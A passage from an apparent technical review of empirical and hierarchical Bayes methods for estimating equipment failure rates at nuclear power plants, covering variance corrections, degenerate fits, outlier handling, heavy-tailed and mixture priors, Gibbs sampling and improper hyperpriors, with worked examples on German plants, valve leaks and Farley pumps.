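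Var(λ | data) ≈ (α + x)/(β + T)² + δₘ² Var(m) + 2 δₘ δ_α Cov(m, α) + δ_α² Var(α)

with δₘ = β²(α + x) / [α(β + T)²] and δ_α = (T − x/m) / (β + T)²

The variances and covariance of m and α on the right come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and a sharper peak means a more precise fit. The slope δ_α is zero for a plant whose raw rate equals the population mean and grows as the raw rate moves away from that mean, so the correction affects outlying plants most.

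For the twelve German plants, the estimated shape α is 0.955, with a standard error of 0.77. The estimated mean is 6.25 failures per 100,000 hours, with a standard error of 2.4. The covariance of the two estimates is zero because all the plants ran for the same time. Correcting for the uncertainty in these estimates raises the standard deviation for the plant with seven failures from 7.2 to 8.9, and about two-thirds of the added variance comes from the uncertain shape. Using the gamma distribution with the same mean and the larger variance widens that plant's 90% interval from 10–33 to 8–37. For a plant without failures, the correction raises the standard deviation by 12%.

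With 66 plants and 361 scrams, the correction is much smaller, and Atwood and colleagues find that it barely changes the intervals. A rough calculation that assumes equal exposure at every plant gives a similar result. The standard error is about 0.3 for the shape and about 0.13 for the mean, and accounting for these errors adds 6% to Callaway's standard deviation and 3% to Oconee 2's.

The handbook's other, far sparser data set covers the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The 68 plants had 6 failures in 1,993 demands, an average of 0.0030 per demand. The correction widens the intervals noticeably here. There are about as many plants as in the scram data, but at least 62 of the 68 had no failures. The small number of failures alone gives the population mean a standard error of about 40%, compared with about 12% for the scrams.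 The shape is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether failures fell at the same plant or at plants with few demands. The fitted beta also has an implausibly low lower bound, which a variance correction can't fix because it comes from the distribution's shape.

The correction leaves every posterior mean unchanged. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below*, the documentation for a program that applies the correction, adds that the corrected distributions for individual plants no longer come from updating any single prior. An analyst who receives another year of data therefore has to refit the whole fleet instead of adding the new failures and hours to the corrected parameters.

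### Fits that collapse to a single rate

Sometimes the search for a maximum does not converge. α and β increase without limit while their ratio stays fixed, and the gamma curve narrows to a spike at the population mean. In this degenerate fit, every plant gets the pooled rate.

When all the plants have the same exposure, the fitted population distribution collapses to a spike whenever the variance of the counts (dividing by the number of plants) is no larger than their mean. This is a problem for reliable equipment. Suppose ten plants have run equally long, three have had one failure and seven have had none. The mean count is 0.3 and the variance is 0.21, so the fit is a spike. The same is true of any fleet with equal exposures in which no plant has had more than one failure, even if the true rates differ tenfold. Counts this small cannot show whether the plants differ, but an analyst who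 uses the spike as a prior treats them as proof that the plants are identical.

The RADS program stops searching when β exceeds the total exposure of the fleet, and reports that the distribution is concentrated at a single point. A gamma prior acts like a record of β hours, so beyond that limit a plant's interval would be narrower than the one from pooling all the data. For failures on demand, the program stops when a + b exceeds the total number of demands. The Kass–Steffey correction does not help in these cases because it requires a peak with measurable curvature.

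The gamma likelihood for the German data has a maximum at β = 15,280 hours. Bunea and colleagues use these data to illustrate their claim that the gamma likelihood never has a maximum and only approaches one along a ridge, but their plot stops at β = 5,000 hours. The behavior they describe does occur when the fit is degenerate.

### Vaurio's moment method

Vaurio (1987), in *On Analytic Empirical Bayes Estimation of Failure Rates*, avoided the search by matching moments: the analyst computes a mean and a variance from the plants' records and chooses the gamma distribution that has both. He designed the matching so that the results would agree with classical confidence limits. Bunea and colleagues set out the method for n + 1 plants with the same exposure T. If m is the average of the raw rates and s² is their sample variance, then

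V = s² + m/(nT), α = m²/V, β = m/V

The small added term keeps V above zero once any plant has had a failure, so the fitted population cannot collapse to a single rate. In this version, however, V includes the chance scatter in the raw rates, which the analyst would have to subtract to estimate the true differences between plants. The fitted population is therefore usually too wide, and the plants' estimates shrink too little toward the mean. Bunea and colleagues also note that the method does not work if no plant has had a failure or if there are only two plants.

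Their more serious complaint is that the method is non-conservative, meaning it can make a plant look safer than it is. In their Dirichlet paper, they test it on six plants that have each run for 10,000 hours. Five had five failures each, and the sixth, the plant of interest, had none. They report an estimate of 5.8 failures per 100,000 hours from Vaurio's method, compared with 13 from their own two-stage model.

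The lower figure does not follow from Vaurio's method as Bunea and colleagues describe it. The average raw rate is 41.7 per 100,000 hours, or 4.17 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the sample variance is 4.17 × 10⁻⁸. Adding m/(nT) = 0.83 × 10⁻⁸ gives V = 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. Then α = 3.47, β = 8,333 hours, and the posterior mean is 3.47/18,333, or 19 per 100,000 hours. Bunea and colleagues most likely made a calculation error, because multiplying the sample variance by six, the number of plants, reproduces all four figures they print for Vaurio's method in this set of tests. With the error corrected, Vaurio's estimate is higher than theirs, so the main example no longer supports the charge of non-conservatism.

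The same six records also show how much the choice of method can matter in a small fleet. The sample variance of the raw rates equals m/T, the scatter expected from chance alone, so it gives no evidence that the plants differ. A maximum likelihood fit is degenerate. Hill and colleagues also subtract the expected scatter, but they multiply the shrinkage towards the mean by (k − 3)/(k − 1), where k is the number of units, to allow for error in the fitted population. With six plants the factor is 0.6.

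| Method | Estimate for the plant with no failures, per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 |
| Two-stage Dirichlet model | 13 |
| Vaurio's moments, recalculated | 19 |
| Hill and colleagues | 25 |
| Maximum likelihood (degenerate) | 42 |

Vaurio continued to defend simple methods. Vaurio and Jänkälä (2004), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities*, objected that two-stage results depend on the analyst's choice of integration ranges, and that numerical integration is a burden when a realistic risk assessment contains hundreds of components. Faster computers have mostly removed the computational burden, but they don't resolve the first objection, which concerns the hyperprior.

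### Does empirical Bayes count the data twice?

Bunea and colleagues say their objection to using a plant's data twice applies to most empirical Bayes methods, and suggest that the double use may make the results less conservative.

Leaving the plant out when fitting the population, an obvious remedy, gives a very poor estimate for the German plant that had seven failures. The counts at the other eleven plants vary hardly more than they would by chance, so the best fit is a narrow curve, about gamma(6.5, 155,000). Updating it with seven failures in 24,000 hours gives 7.5 per 100,000 hours, compared with 20.3 when the fit includes the plant and 29.2 for the raw rate. The seven failures are strong evidence that the population is wider than this curve, but the analyst has fixed the prior and cannot take that evidence into account. Leaving the candidate weights at 25 to 1 is a milder form of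 the same mistake.

The plant being estimated belongs in the data used to fit the population for the same reason that it belongs in the data used to weight the candidate populations in Deely and Lindley's version, which involves no double counting. The real problem is that keeping only the best-fitting population makes the intervals too narrow. The handbook keeps the method and corrects the variance with the Kass–Steffey formula, which seems right for 66 plants with 361 scrams. With six plants, or six failures, the candidate populations that empirical Bayes discards may have very different means and tails, and a first-order correction to the variance cannot make up for their loss.

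### Accuracy on valve leaks and pump failures

The NRC commissioned a study by Hill and colleagues to find out whether these estimates are more accurate than raw rates. The study used data on globe valve leaks up to 1979 from the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, an industry database. The units are eight types of valve, distinguished by what opens and closes them. Exposures range from 0.55 million to 237 million hours. The fitted gamma distribution has a mean of 1.20 leaks per million hours and a variance of 1.17.

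| Valve operator | Leaks | Million hours | Raw rate | Empirical Bayes estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31 | 236.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mechanical | 13 | 7.6 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| Hydraulic | 7 | 1.7 | 4.14 | 3.35 |
| Other or undefined | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Explosive | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.56 |

The true rates are unknown, so Hill and colleagues used simulation to compare the accuracy of the two estimates in the table. They drew artificial true rates from the fitted gamma, simulated leaks over the real exposures, and measured the squared error of each estimate. In one experiment they drew ten sets of eight rates and simulated 500 sets of leaks for each. Empirical Bayes had 26% less total error than the raw rates, although it did worse for two of the ten sets. It helped most when the eight true rates were close together.

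In a second experiment, they drew 1,000 sets of rates and looked at each type of valve separately. The total error fell by 18%. It fell by nearly half for explosive valves, which have the shortest exposure, and rose slightly for manual valves, whose raw rate is already so precise that the rise hardly matters.

These figures favour the method because the simulated rates came from a gamma distribution, which the estimator assumes. They are also averages, and the estimate for an individual unit can be much worse. In a smaller simulation, one unit had a true rate of 0.04 leaks per million hours and a short exposure. Shrinking its estimate towards a mean above 1 made the average squared error about a hundred times that of the raw rate. Over all eight units in that simulation, the two methods performed equally well.

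The last row of the table contains a mistake that no simulation from a gamma could reveal. Empirical Bayes gives explosive valves a leak rate four times that of manual valves, although the data show no leaks in explosive valves. Hill and colleagues first remark that the true rate is surely above zero, with a question mark after "surely", but then explain that these valves are designed so that they cannot leak, which means the raw rate of zero was correct. An engineer who knew this would not have called the eight types exchangeable, and Hill and colleagues conclude that analysts should build such knowledge into the statistical model.

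Gribok and colleagues later tested the methods on real failures instead of simulated ones. They estimated each American plant's failure rates for five kinds of component from 1998 to 2000 data, then compared the estimates with the raw rates for 2001 to 2015, which they treated as the truth. The most accurate methods had errors as small as half those of the raw 1998 to 2000 rates. These methods were an empirical Bayes method that assumes no particular shape for the population, an estimator of the James–Stein type and, to their surprise, the industry average. Fitted gamma populations did less well and fell into the same group as the raw rates. The industry average did well even though a statistical test had firmly rejected a common rate for all plants. One possible reason is that rates drift, so the early differences between plants may have been poor predictors of their rates over the next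 fifteen years.

The gains were uneven too. For motor-driven pumps, the shape-free method did better than the raw rate at 66 of 99 plants and worse at the other 33, and nobody can tell beforehand which plants will do worse. Gribok and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be especially severe for a plant whose failure rate really is unusually high, because shrinkage pulls its estimate down towards the rest of the fleet.

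## Outlying units: robust and mixture populations from the 1980s on

When shrinkage pulls down the estimate for a plant with a very high failure rate, the risk assessment understates the danger where it is greatest. An extreme plant can also worsen the estimates for the other plants. The analyst fits the population distribution to all the records, so one very high count widens it, and each of the other plants' estimates then draws less on the rest of the data.

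The German data show how large this second effect can be. A plant with 24,000 hours gets a weight of 0.13 on its own record under the narrow gamma fitted without the seven-failure plant, and 0.61 under the gamma fitted to all twelve plants. The estimate for the plant with three failures rises from 5.3 to 10.1 per 100,000 hours, although its own data are unchanged. If the seven failures had a purely local cause, such as a badly installed pump, the other eleven plants get noisier estimates for no good reason.

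### Tests for outliers

One response is to test for outliers before fitting a model. In *Analysis of Failure Rate Data with Compound Models*, a study for the NRC, Shultis, Eckhoff and colleagues (1982) compared several tests on three kinds of simulated data.

| Data | Tests compared | Most powerful test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, as if known exactly | Fisher's (the suspect's share of the total); normal conversion (take cube roots, then measure the distance from the mean in standard deviations); integration (tail area of the fitted gamma) | Normal conversion |
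| Failure counts and exposures | Marginal (tail probability under the negative binomial); binomial (chance that so few units reach the suspect's count) | Depends on the failure rate and exposures |
| Times to failure | Fisher's; Dixon's (gaps between ordered values) | Fisher's |

Plant records are usually counts and exposures. For these, the marginal test computes the probability that at least one unit in the fleet would have a rate as high as the suspect's. If this probability is below 5%, or 1% for a stricter test, the analyst declares the suspect unit an outlier.

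The result of an outlier test depends heavily on whether the suspect unit is included when fitting the population. In simulated fleets of 20 units, Shultis and colleagues never detected an outlier when they included the suspect, because it widened the fitted gamma enough to make its own count look ordinary. Similarly, for the German plants, the chance that at least one plant has seven or more failures is 30% under the gamma fitted to all twelve, but 0.6% under the gamma fitted without the seven-failure plant. Leaving the suspect out makes false alarms more common, but a test that includes it may detect nothing. A fit without the seven-failure plant can be useful for the test and still be a poor prior for that plant, as found earlier, because the test checks whether the plant resembles the others, whereas the prior has to allow for the possibility that it does not.

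Shultis and colleagues recommend the marginal test, with the suspect unit excluded, when the average rate is above 5 per 100,000 hours or exposures are unequal. For lower rates and equal exposures, they found that the best practical choice was the binomial test with a single common rate for all units. None of the tests for counts could find unusually good units, because a unit with a very low failure rate and an ordinary unit will often both have zero failures.

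Two or more outliers can inflate the measured spread so much that none stands out, which statisticians call masking. In swamping, an analyst tests an ordinary unit together with an outlier and wrongly labels both as outliers. Shultis and colleagues suggest sorting the units, finding the largest gap and testing everything above it as a group.

After a test flags an outlier, the analyst must still decide what to do with it. Deleting it removes the worst record from a safety study. Treating it separately makes the estimates jump at the test's threshold, where one more failure takes a unit from full shrinkage to none.

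### Populations with heavier tails

A population distribution with heavier tails makes the change gradual. Donald Gaver, a statistician at the US Naval Postgraduate School, developed this idea in *Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses* (Gaver, 1985). Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, extended it in a report that became a 1987 article in the journal *Technometrics*. They replaced the gamma with a log-Student-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows Student's t instead of a normal distribution:

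ln λ = μ + τt, where t has n degrees of freedom

The distribution has heavy tails when n is small and approaches Kaplan's lognormal as n grows. The analyst fits μ and τ by maximum likelihood, as in other empirical Bayes methods.

The peak of a unit's posterior distribution for ln λ shows how a heavy tail limits shrinkage. It satisfies

λT = x − w(ln λ − μ)/τ², with w = (1 + 1/n)/(1 + d²/n) and d = (ln λ − μ)/τ

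Pooling in effect deducts some failures from the record of a unit with a high rate, then divides the rest by the hours to get the estimate. With a lognormal population, w is 1 and the deduction keeps growing with distance from the centre. With a log-Student-t population, w falls as the distance grows, so the deduction peaks at (n + 1)/(2τ√n) failures and then declines. With a gamma population, the deduction is βλ − α failures, which rises linearly with the rate.

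Suppose one unit has had 6 failures in 5,000 hours and another 60 in 50,000 hours, so both have a raw rate of 120 per 100,000 hours. The table compares a gamma(2, 20,000) population, which has a mean of 10 per 100,000 hours, with a lognormal and a log-Student-t (n = 5) that have the same mean and standard deviation of ln λ.

| Population | Deducted from 6 failures | Estimate per 100,000 hours | Deducted from 60 failures | Estimate per 100,000 hours |
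|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 4.4 | 32 | 15.7 | 89 |
| Lognormal | 3.1 | 57 | 4.2 | 112 |
| Log-Student-t | 1.9 | 82 | 1.7 | 117 |

In this example, a log-Student-t population lowers a unit's estimated rate by the equivalent of at most 2.2 failures. That is a large share of a short record but a small share of 60 failures, so a unit with strong evidence of a high rate is shrunk little. With a gamma population, the estimate for a unit with 60 failures is still a quarter below its raw rate.

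Gaver tried the method on 254 systems aboard a Navy ship, of which 178 had no failures in a year. The worst system had 11 failures. Its estimate was 8.6 when the population was assumed to be nearly lognormal and 10.2 when it was assumed to be heavy-tailed, while the estimates for systems with one failure or none hardly differed between the two populations.

Heavy tails also reduce how far unusually low rates are pulled toward the average, which is less welcome in a safety study. In data from Kaplan's 1983 article on losses of feedwater flow, the heavy tail mainly lowered the estimates for systems with good records. One system had no losses in eight years, and its estimated rate was 0.59 a year with the nearly lognormal population and 0.087 with the heavy-tailed one. The very low estimate depends on how Gaver handled the zero count, which has no logarithm. He entered it as a third of an event.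 For the system with the highest rate, 7 losses a year, the two estimates were 6.4 and 6.6.

The gains in simulations were also small. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh drew sets of 15 true rates from a distribution with heavier tails than the lognormal. In one set of 200 trials, the mean squared error for the unit with the highest true rate was 0.32 for the raw rate, 0.33 with heavy-tailed shrinkage and 0.35 with nearly lognormal shrinkage. For the middle unit, both kinds of shrinkage cut the error by about a third relative to the raw rate.

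### Ten pumps at the Farley plant

The best-known data in the article cover ten pumps in different systems of the Farley 1 reactor, so the units here are pumps within one plant. The last column of the table uses a gamma population fitted by maximum likelihood, with α = 0.82 and β = 1,260 hours. The running modes come from SMPracticals' *Pump Failure Data*, the documentation for a statistical software package. Rates are per 100,000 hours.

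| Pump | Running mode | Failures | Hours | Raw rate | Gamma estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous | 5 | 94,320 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 15,720 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| 3 | Continuous | 5 | 62,880 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 4 | Continuous | 14 | 125,760 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | Intermittent or standby | 3 | 5,240 | 57 | 59 |
| 6 | Continuous | 19 | 31,440 | 60 | 61 |
| 7 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 1,048 | 95 | 79 |
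| 8 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 1,048 | 95 | 79 |
| 9 | Intermittent or standby | 4 | 2,096 | 191 | 144 |
| 10 | Intermittent or standby | 22 | 10,480 | 210 | 194 |

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found that the gamma, lognormal and log-Student-t populations gave similar estimates. All three shrank the highest rate, that of pump 10, only modestly, partly because that pump had 22 failures. The raw rates also differ fortyfold, so any fitted population is very wide and shrinks every pump's rate only weakly. Even pumps 7 and 8, with one failure each, keep most of their raw rate.

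Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suspected that the ten pumps were not one population, and running mode supports this. The four continuous pumps had a pooled rate of 13.7 failures per 100,000 hours, and the six intermittent and standby pumps had a pooled rate of 90. When the two groups were fitted separately, the estimates within each group were much more consistent. The groups still overlap, although Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh write that the intermittent and standby pumps have consistently higher rates. Pump 2, which did not run continuously, had a lower rate than three of the continuous pumps, and pump 6, which did, failed about as often as pump 5, which did not.

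From this and two other data sets, they concluded that a gamma population "may be relatively harmless". That seems too general, because the units with the highest rates in their examples mostly had enough failures that their estimates would shrink little anyway. The choice of population matters more when an exceptional unit has a short record.

Batting averages are such a case, and later results are available to check the estimates. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) reanalyze a famous data set of 18 baseball players. Each had batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and the task was to predict his average for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente started at 0.400 and averaged 0.346 for the rest of the season. Assuming a normal population gave a prediction of 0.290 for him, while assuming a Cauchy population, which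 has very heavy tails, gave 0.314. Widening the normal distribution would also have raised his prediction, but it would have reduced shrinkage by the same proportion for every player.

The Cauchy population lowered the total squared error over the 18 players by 5%. All of this gain came from Clemente, and the printed predictions show an increase of about 6% for the other 17. A heavy tail shrinks extreme records less, which improves predictions when those records reflect real differences but worsens them when they reflect luck. Thurman Munson, for example, started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, so his estimate needed more shrinkage than it got.

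### A mixture of two populations

A mixture prior assumes that most units belong to a main population and a few belong to a broad one that allows almost any rate. The NRC's training course on advanced Bayesian methods, *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Kelly and Smith, 2009), lists mixture priors among its topics.

Suppose the main population is gamma(2, 20,000 hours) with a weight of 0.9, and the broad one is gamma(0.5, 500 hours) with a weight of 0.1. The middle 90% of the main population lies between 1.8 and 24 failures per 100,000 hours, and the middle 90% of the broad one lies between 0.4 and 384. These weights give each unit its own probability of belonging to the broad population, whereas the weights in Kaplan's procedure apply to the whole fleet at once.

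Take the unit with 6 failures in 5,000 hours. The negative binomial formula gives the probability of its record under each component:

- Main: 7 × (20/25)² × (5/25)⁶ = 0.000287
- Broad: 0.2256 × (500/5,500)^0.5 × (5,000/5,500)⁶ = 0.0384

The record is 134 times as probable under the broad component, which easily outweighs the prior odds of 9 to 1 against it. The probability that the unit belongs to the broad component is

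0.1 × 0.0384 / (0.1 × 0.0384 + 0.9 × 0.000287) = 0.94

Updating each component separately gives means of 8/25,000, or 32 per 100,000 hours, for the main one and 6.5/5,500, or 118, for the broad one. The posterior mean is therefore

0.94 × 118 + 0.06 × 32 = 113 failures per 100,000 hours

or 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, close to the raw rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³. The main population alone would have given 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The next table repeats the calculation for other counts in 5,000 hours, with rates per 100,000 hours.

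| Failures | Raw rate | Main population alone | Probability of the broad component | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 24 | 0.55 | 56 |
| 6 | 120 | 32 | 0.94 | 113 |
| 8 | 160 | 40 | 0.995 | 154 |

Allowing for outliers barely changes the estimates for units with few failures. The unit with four failures is the hard case, because its mean of 56 averages two very different possible rates, about 24 and about 82. An analyst should report both rates.

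### How much the data reveal about the tail

The example assumed a mixture weight of 0.1, but a small fleet provides little data to check that assumption. Even if an analyst knew that exactly one of twelve plants belonged to the broad component, the 90% interval for the weight, starting from a uniform prior, would run from 3% to 32%. In practice the memberships are also uncertain, and the one or two outlying plants provide almost all the evidence about the broad component's shape.

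The weight matters most for borderline units. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the estimate from 113 to 82 for the unit with six failures and from 56 to 30 for the unit with four.

Heavy-tailed distributions have the same weakness. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh doubted that anyone could estimate the degrees of freedom accurately from scanty data, so they set the value by hand. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) also objects that heavy-tailed and mixture priors typically require the analyst to specify the tail index or the mixture weights. Standard measures of fit do not settle the choice of population either. For the 18 baseball players, Pericchi and Perez found that two common criteria barely distinguished the populations and slightly favoured the normal one, which predicted worse.

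An analyst who uses these methods should therefore try several weights or degrees of freedom and report how much the estimates change. If the conclusion of the risk assessment depends on the choice, the failure counts alone cannot support that conclusion.

### Looking for the cause

An outlier may also come from the way a plant keeps its records. Suppose four of the unit's six failures were minor leaks that other plants log as routine maintenance. By the fleet's definition the unit has had two failures, and the mixture estimate falls from 113 to 20. The original calculation could not have revealed this, since it counted all six events as failures.

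The exposure measure can mislead in the same way. A standby pump may deteriorate while idle or fail on starting, and dividing those failures by a few running hours gives a very high hourly rate. This could explain part of the difference between the Farley pumps. If so, failures per demand would be a better measure for some of them.

When a unit is an outlier, someone should therefore first check its maintenance records and equipment. Gaver intended his method partly for this purpose. A small w marks a unit that fits poorly with the rest, and he hoped that understanding such units would suggest ways to improve them. The analyst can then correct any reporting error, or add a covariate for a known difference such as running mode or, for Callaway's scrams, the age of the plant. *Regression Analysis of Hierarchical Poisson-like Event Rate Data* (Gaver, O'Muircheartaigh and Jacobs, 1990) compared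 gamma and log-Student-t populations in models that include covariates.

Automatic methods can make it easier to skip the search. *Robust Hierarchical Modeling of Counts under Zero-inflation and Outliers* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2021) develops a model for counts in which extreme outliers drop out of the posterior distribution. This protects the estimates for the other units, but in a fleet of reactors the unit that drops out may be the one that most needs attention.

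If the risk assessment needs a figure before the search is finished, a heavy-tailed or mixture population can supply one. For the unit with six failures, 113 is a safer provisional estimate than 32 unless there is already good reason to doubt the record. If engineers then find and replace a faulty part, the old record describes the pump before the repair and should not go into the new estimate unchanged.

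## Full hierarchical Bayes and the dispute over hyperpriors, 1987 to 2003

Empirical Bayes and the robust methods settle on one population before estimating each plant's rate. Hierarchical Bayes gives the hyperparameters a hyperprior and averages over all the populations that the data leave plausible, as Kaplan did with a grid of candidates. For a gamma population, Deely and Lindley's form of the posterior becomes, for plant i,

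p(λᵢ | data) = ∫∫ p(λᵢ | α + xᵢ, β + Tᵢ) p(α, β | data) dα dβ

where the first factor is the gamma density from the usual update. The result is a continuous mixture of gamma curves, and uncertainty about α and β widens every plant's distribution. The Kass–Steffey correction adjusts only the variance, whereas here the mean and the tails change as well.

For a long time, the double integral was hard to compute. Most risk analysts therefore used either Kaplan's sums or parametric empirical Bayes, according to Kelly and Atwood's *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability* (2008). This changed with WinBUGS, a free program that draws random samples from the posterior instead of computing the integral.

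### One cycle of Gibbs sampling

WinBUGS runs a Markov chain, a sequence of random values in which each depends only on the one before. Kelly and Smith explain the two techniques needed to generate it. Gibbs sampling updates one unknown at a time, drawing it from its distribution given the current values of all the others. When that distribution has no standard form, a Metropolis step proposes a new value and accepts it with a calculated probability.

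We return to the twelve German plants. For illustration, we give α an exponential hyperprior with mean 1 and β an exponential hyperprior with mean 20,000 hours, and start the chain at α = 1 and β = 16,000 hours.

1. Draw a rate for each plant from gamma(α + xᵢ, β + Tᵢ). For a plant without failures this is gamma(1, 40,000), and for the plant with seven it is gamma(8, 40,000). Suppose the twelve rates add up to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.
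2. Draw a new β. Given α and the rates, it follows a gamma distribution with parameters 12α + 1 = 13 and 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 1/20,000 = 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, which has a mean of 16,900 hours. Suppose the draw is 15,000.
3. Propose a new α by adding a small random number to the old one. Suppose the proposal is α′ = 1.3. Calculate

r = [Γ(α)/Γ(α′)]¹² × Q^(α′ − α) × e^(−(α′ − α))

where Q is the product of βλᵢ over the twelve plants. If Q is 0.00136, then r = 3.66 × 0.138 × 0.741 = 0.37. The chain moves to 1.3 with probability 0.37 and otherwise stays at 1. If r had been above 1, it would have moved for certain.

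The ratio r compares the posterior density at the two values of α, so the constant that makes the posterior integrate to 1 cancels out and the analyst doesn't have to calculate it. The starting values have little effect after many cycles, so the analyst discards the early cycles and treats the remaining rates for each plant as a sample from that plant's posterior. Drawing one extra rate from gamma(α, β) in every cycle gives the predictive distribution for a new unit.

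### Where hierarchical and empirical Bayes part

In their handbook, Atwood and colleagues applied hierarchical and empirical Bayes to the 1984 scram data. For Callaway, hierarchical Bayes gives a mean of 4.97 scrams per 1,000 critical hours, with a 90% interval from 2.87 to 7.51. Empirical Bayes with the Kass–Steffey correction gives 4.93, with an interval from 2.86 to 7.47. With 66 plants and 361 scrams, few population distributions are plausible, so averaging over them gives nearly the same result as using the best-fitting one.

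With twelve plants, the difference between full and empirical Bayes is still modest. One possible hyperprior is uniform in the logarithm of the population mean and in the coefficient of variation v, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 1/√α for a gamma distribution. With this hyperprior, the German plant with seven failures has a posterior mean of 21.5 per 100,000 hours and a standard deviation of 9.4. Empirical Bayes gave a mean of 20.3 and a standard deviation of 7.2, or 8.9 after the correction.

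The methods part completely when the empirical Bayes fit collapses. Take the ten plants from earlier, with equal exposures, one failure at each of three plants and none at the other seven. Empirical Bayes assigned all ten the pooled rate of 0.3 failures per period. Averaged over the population mean, the probability of these counts is proportional to

1 / [(1 + 0.1v²)(1 + 0.2v²)]

The likelihood is highest at v = 0, where all the plants share one rate. But at v = 1, where the standard deviation of the rates equals their mean, it is still 76% as high, so the data barely distinguish identical plants from very different ones. With the same uniform hyperprior, half of the posterior probability lies above v = 1.16. The estimated rate is 0.54 failures per period for plants with one failure and 0.20 for those with none.

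Those estimates depend heavily on the hyperprior, because ten counts of zero or one contain little information about v. A hyperprior that favoured small values of v would move the estimates back towards 0.3.

### Hora and Iman's and Pörn's hyperpriors

In *Bayesian Modeling of Initiating Event Frequencies at Nuclear Power Plants*, Hora and Iman (1990) analysed 63 losses of off-site power at American plants. A plant without off-site power depends on its emergency supplies, and if those also fail, the core may melt. Hora and Iman fitted one model with a common rate for every plant and another in which each plant's rate came from a "superpopulation", their term for the population variability distribution. They had already used a gamma population in 1987.

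They wanted a noninformative hyperprior, one that would let the data decide. A standard recipe is Jeffreys' rule, which sets the density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely data would determine the parameters. For the gamma distribution the rule gives approximately

p(α, β) ∝ 1/(β√α)

Kurt Pörn, whose 1990 dissertation supplied the method for a Swedish reliability database, chose quantities that are easier to interpret. As Bunea and colleagues describe it, he put a density proportional to 1/v on the coefficient of variation, and one proportional to 1/√(m′(1 + m′)) on m′, the expected number of failures in a reference time T. Converted to α and β, his hyperprior is

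p(α, β) ∝ 1/[β√(α(α + β/T))]

Both hyperpriors are improper, meaning the area under each density is infinite. Statisticians often accept improper priors in simpler problems because multiplying by the likelihood usually makes the area finite. Bunea and colleagues warn that this does not always happen in two-stage models, and advise against using an improper hyperprior unless someone has shown that the resulting posterior is proper.

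### A ridge of infinite weight

The trouble comes from populations with almost no spread, the same ones to which a degenerate empirical Bayes fit collapses. As α and β grow with their ratio fixed at m, the likelihood approaches the product of the Poisson probabilities of all the counts at the common rate m. That product is small if the plants clearly differ, but it is still positive, so a plot of the likelihood against α and β has a ridge that extends indefinitely without falling to zero.

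Bunea and colleagues found only the ridge, but for the German plants the likelihood also has a peak, at β = 15,280 hours. Beyond the peak, the likelihood levels off at one-eighteenth of its maximum. Because this plateau extends to infinity, it can still contribute more to the posterior than any peak.

Whether the posterior is proper depends on how fast the hyperprior falls along the ridge. In terms of m and α, Hora and Iman's hyperprior is proportional to 1/(m√α). The area under 1/√α grows without limit as α increases, so the posterior is improper whatever the data. Pörn's hyperprior falls faster, roughly as 1/α, but the area under that curve is also infinite.

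Computing the posterior numerically hides the problem because the calculation has to stop at some finite value of α. The next table shows the posterior means, in failures per 100,000 hours, for two of the German plants under Hora and Iman's hyperprior when the calculation stops at different values of α and leaves β unrestricted.

| Largest α on the grid | Plant with 7 failures | Plant with 0 failures |
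|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| 351 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

As the grid grows, both estimates approach the pooled rate of 6.25. With a grid limit of 10,000, about two-thirds of the posterior weight lies on populations whose standard deviation is less than a tenth of their mean. An analyst who extended the grid to be thorough would conclude that the plants have the same failure rate, although their counts suggest otherwise.

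### Hofer's wrong chance mechanism

Hofer, Hora and colleagues (1997) reported in *On the Solution Approach for Bayesian Modeling of Initiating Event Frequencies* that the superpopulation model seemed to pull its estimates close to a common rate for all plants. Hora and Iman were co-authors, so they were partly criticizing their own earlier work. Analysts had not yet agreed on the cause, but the four blamed the order of integration. The usual calculation integrates over the plants' rates first and the hyperparameters second. When they reversed the order and handled the rates by random simulation, the estimates quickly became specific to each plant.

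Changing the order of integration should make no difference, because a function that is never negative has the same integral in either order. If that integral is finite, so is the posterior's scaling constant. A discrepancy therefore points to an infinite integral or to different numerical limits. The ridge is a likely explanation for both results. Integrating over the rates first includes the whole ridge. Simulating the rates first gives unequal values in each draw, and a very narrow population cannot produce unequal rates, so the ridge disappears from every draw. The average over all possible draws is still infinite, but a finite simulation will not show this. Hofer and colleagues came close to this diagnosis when they suggested that the integrals might not converge uniformly.

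In articles from 1999, Hofer raised a deeper objection, that the standard two-stage model relies on a "wrong chance mechanism", and he proposed a different formula for the posterior. Bunea and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, replied that he had never derived this formula from a joint distribution and had moved between two points of view, one in which the analyst observes the plants' rates and another in which the analyst observes only counts and exposures.

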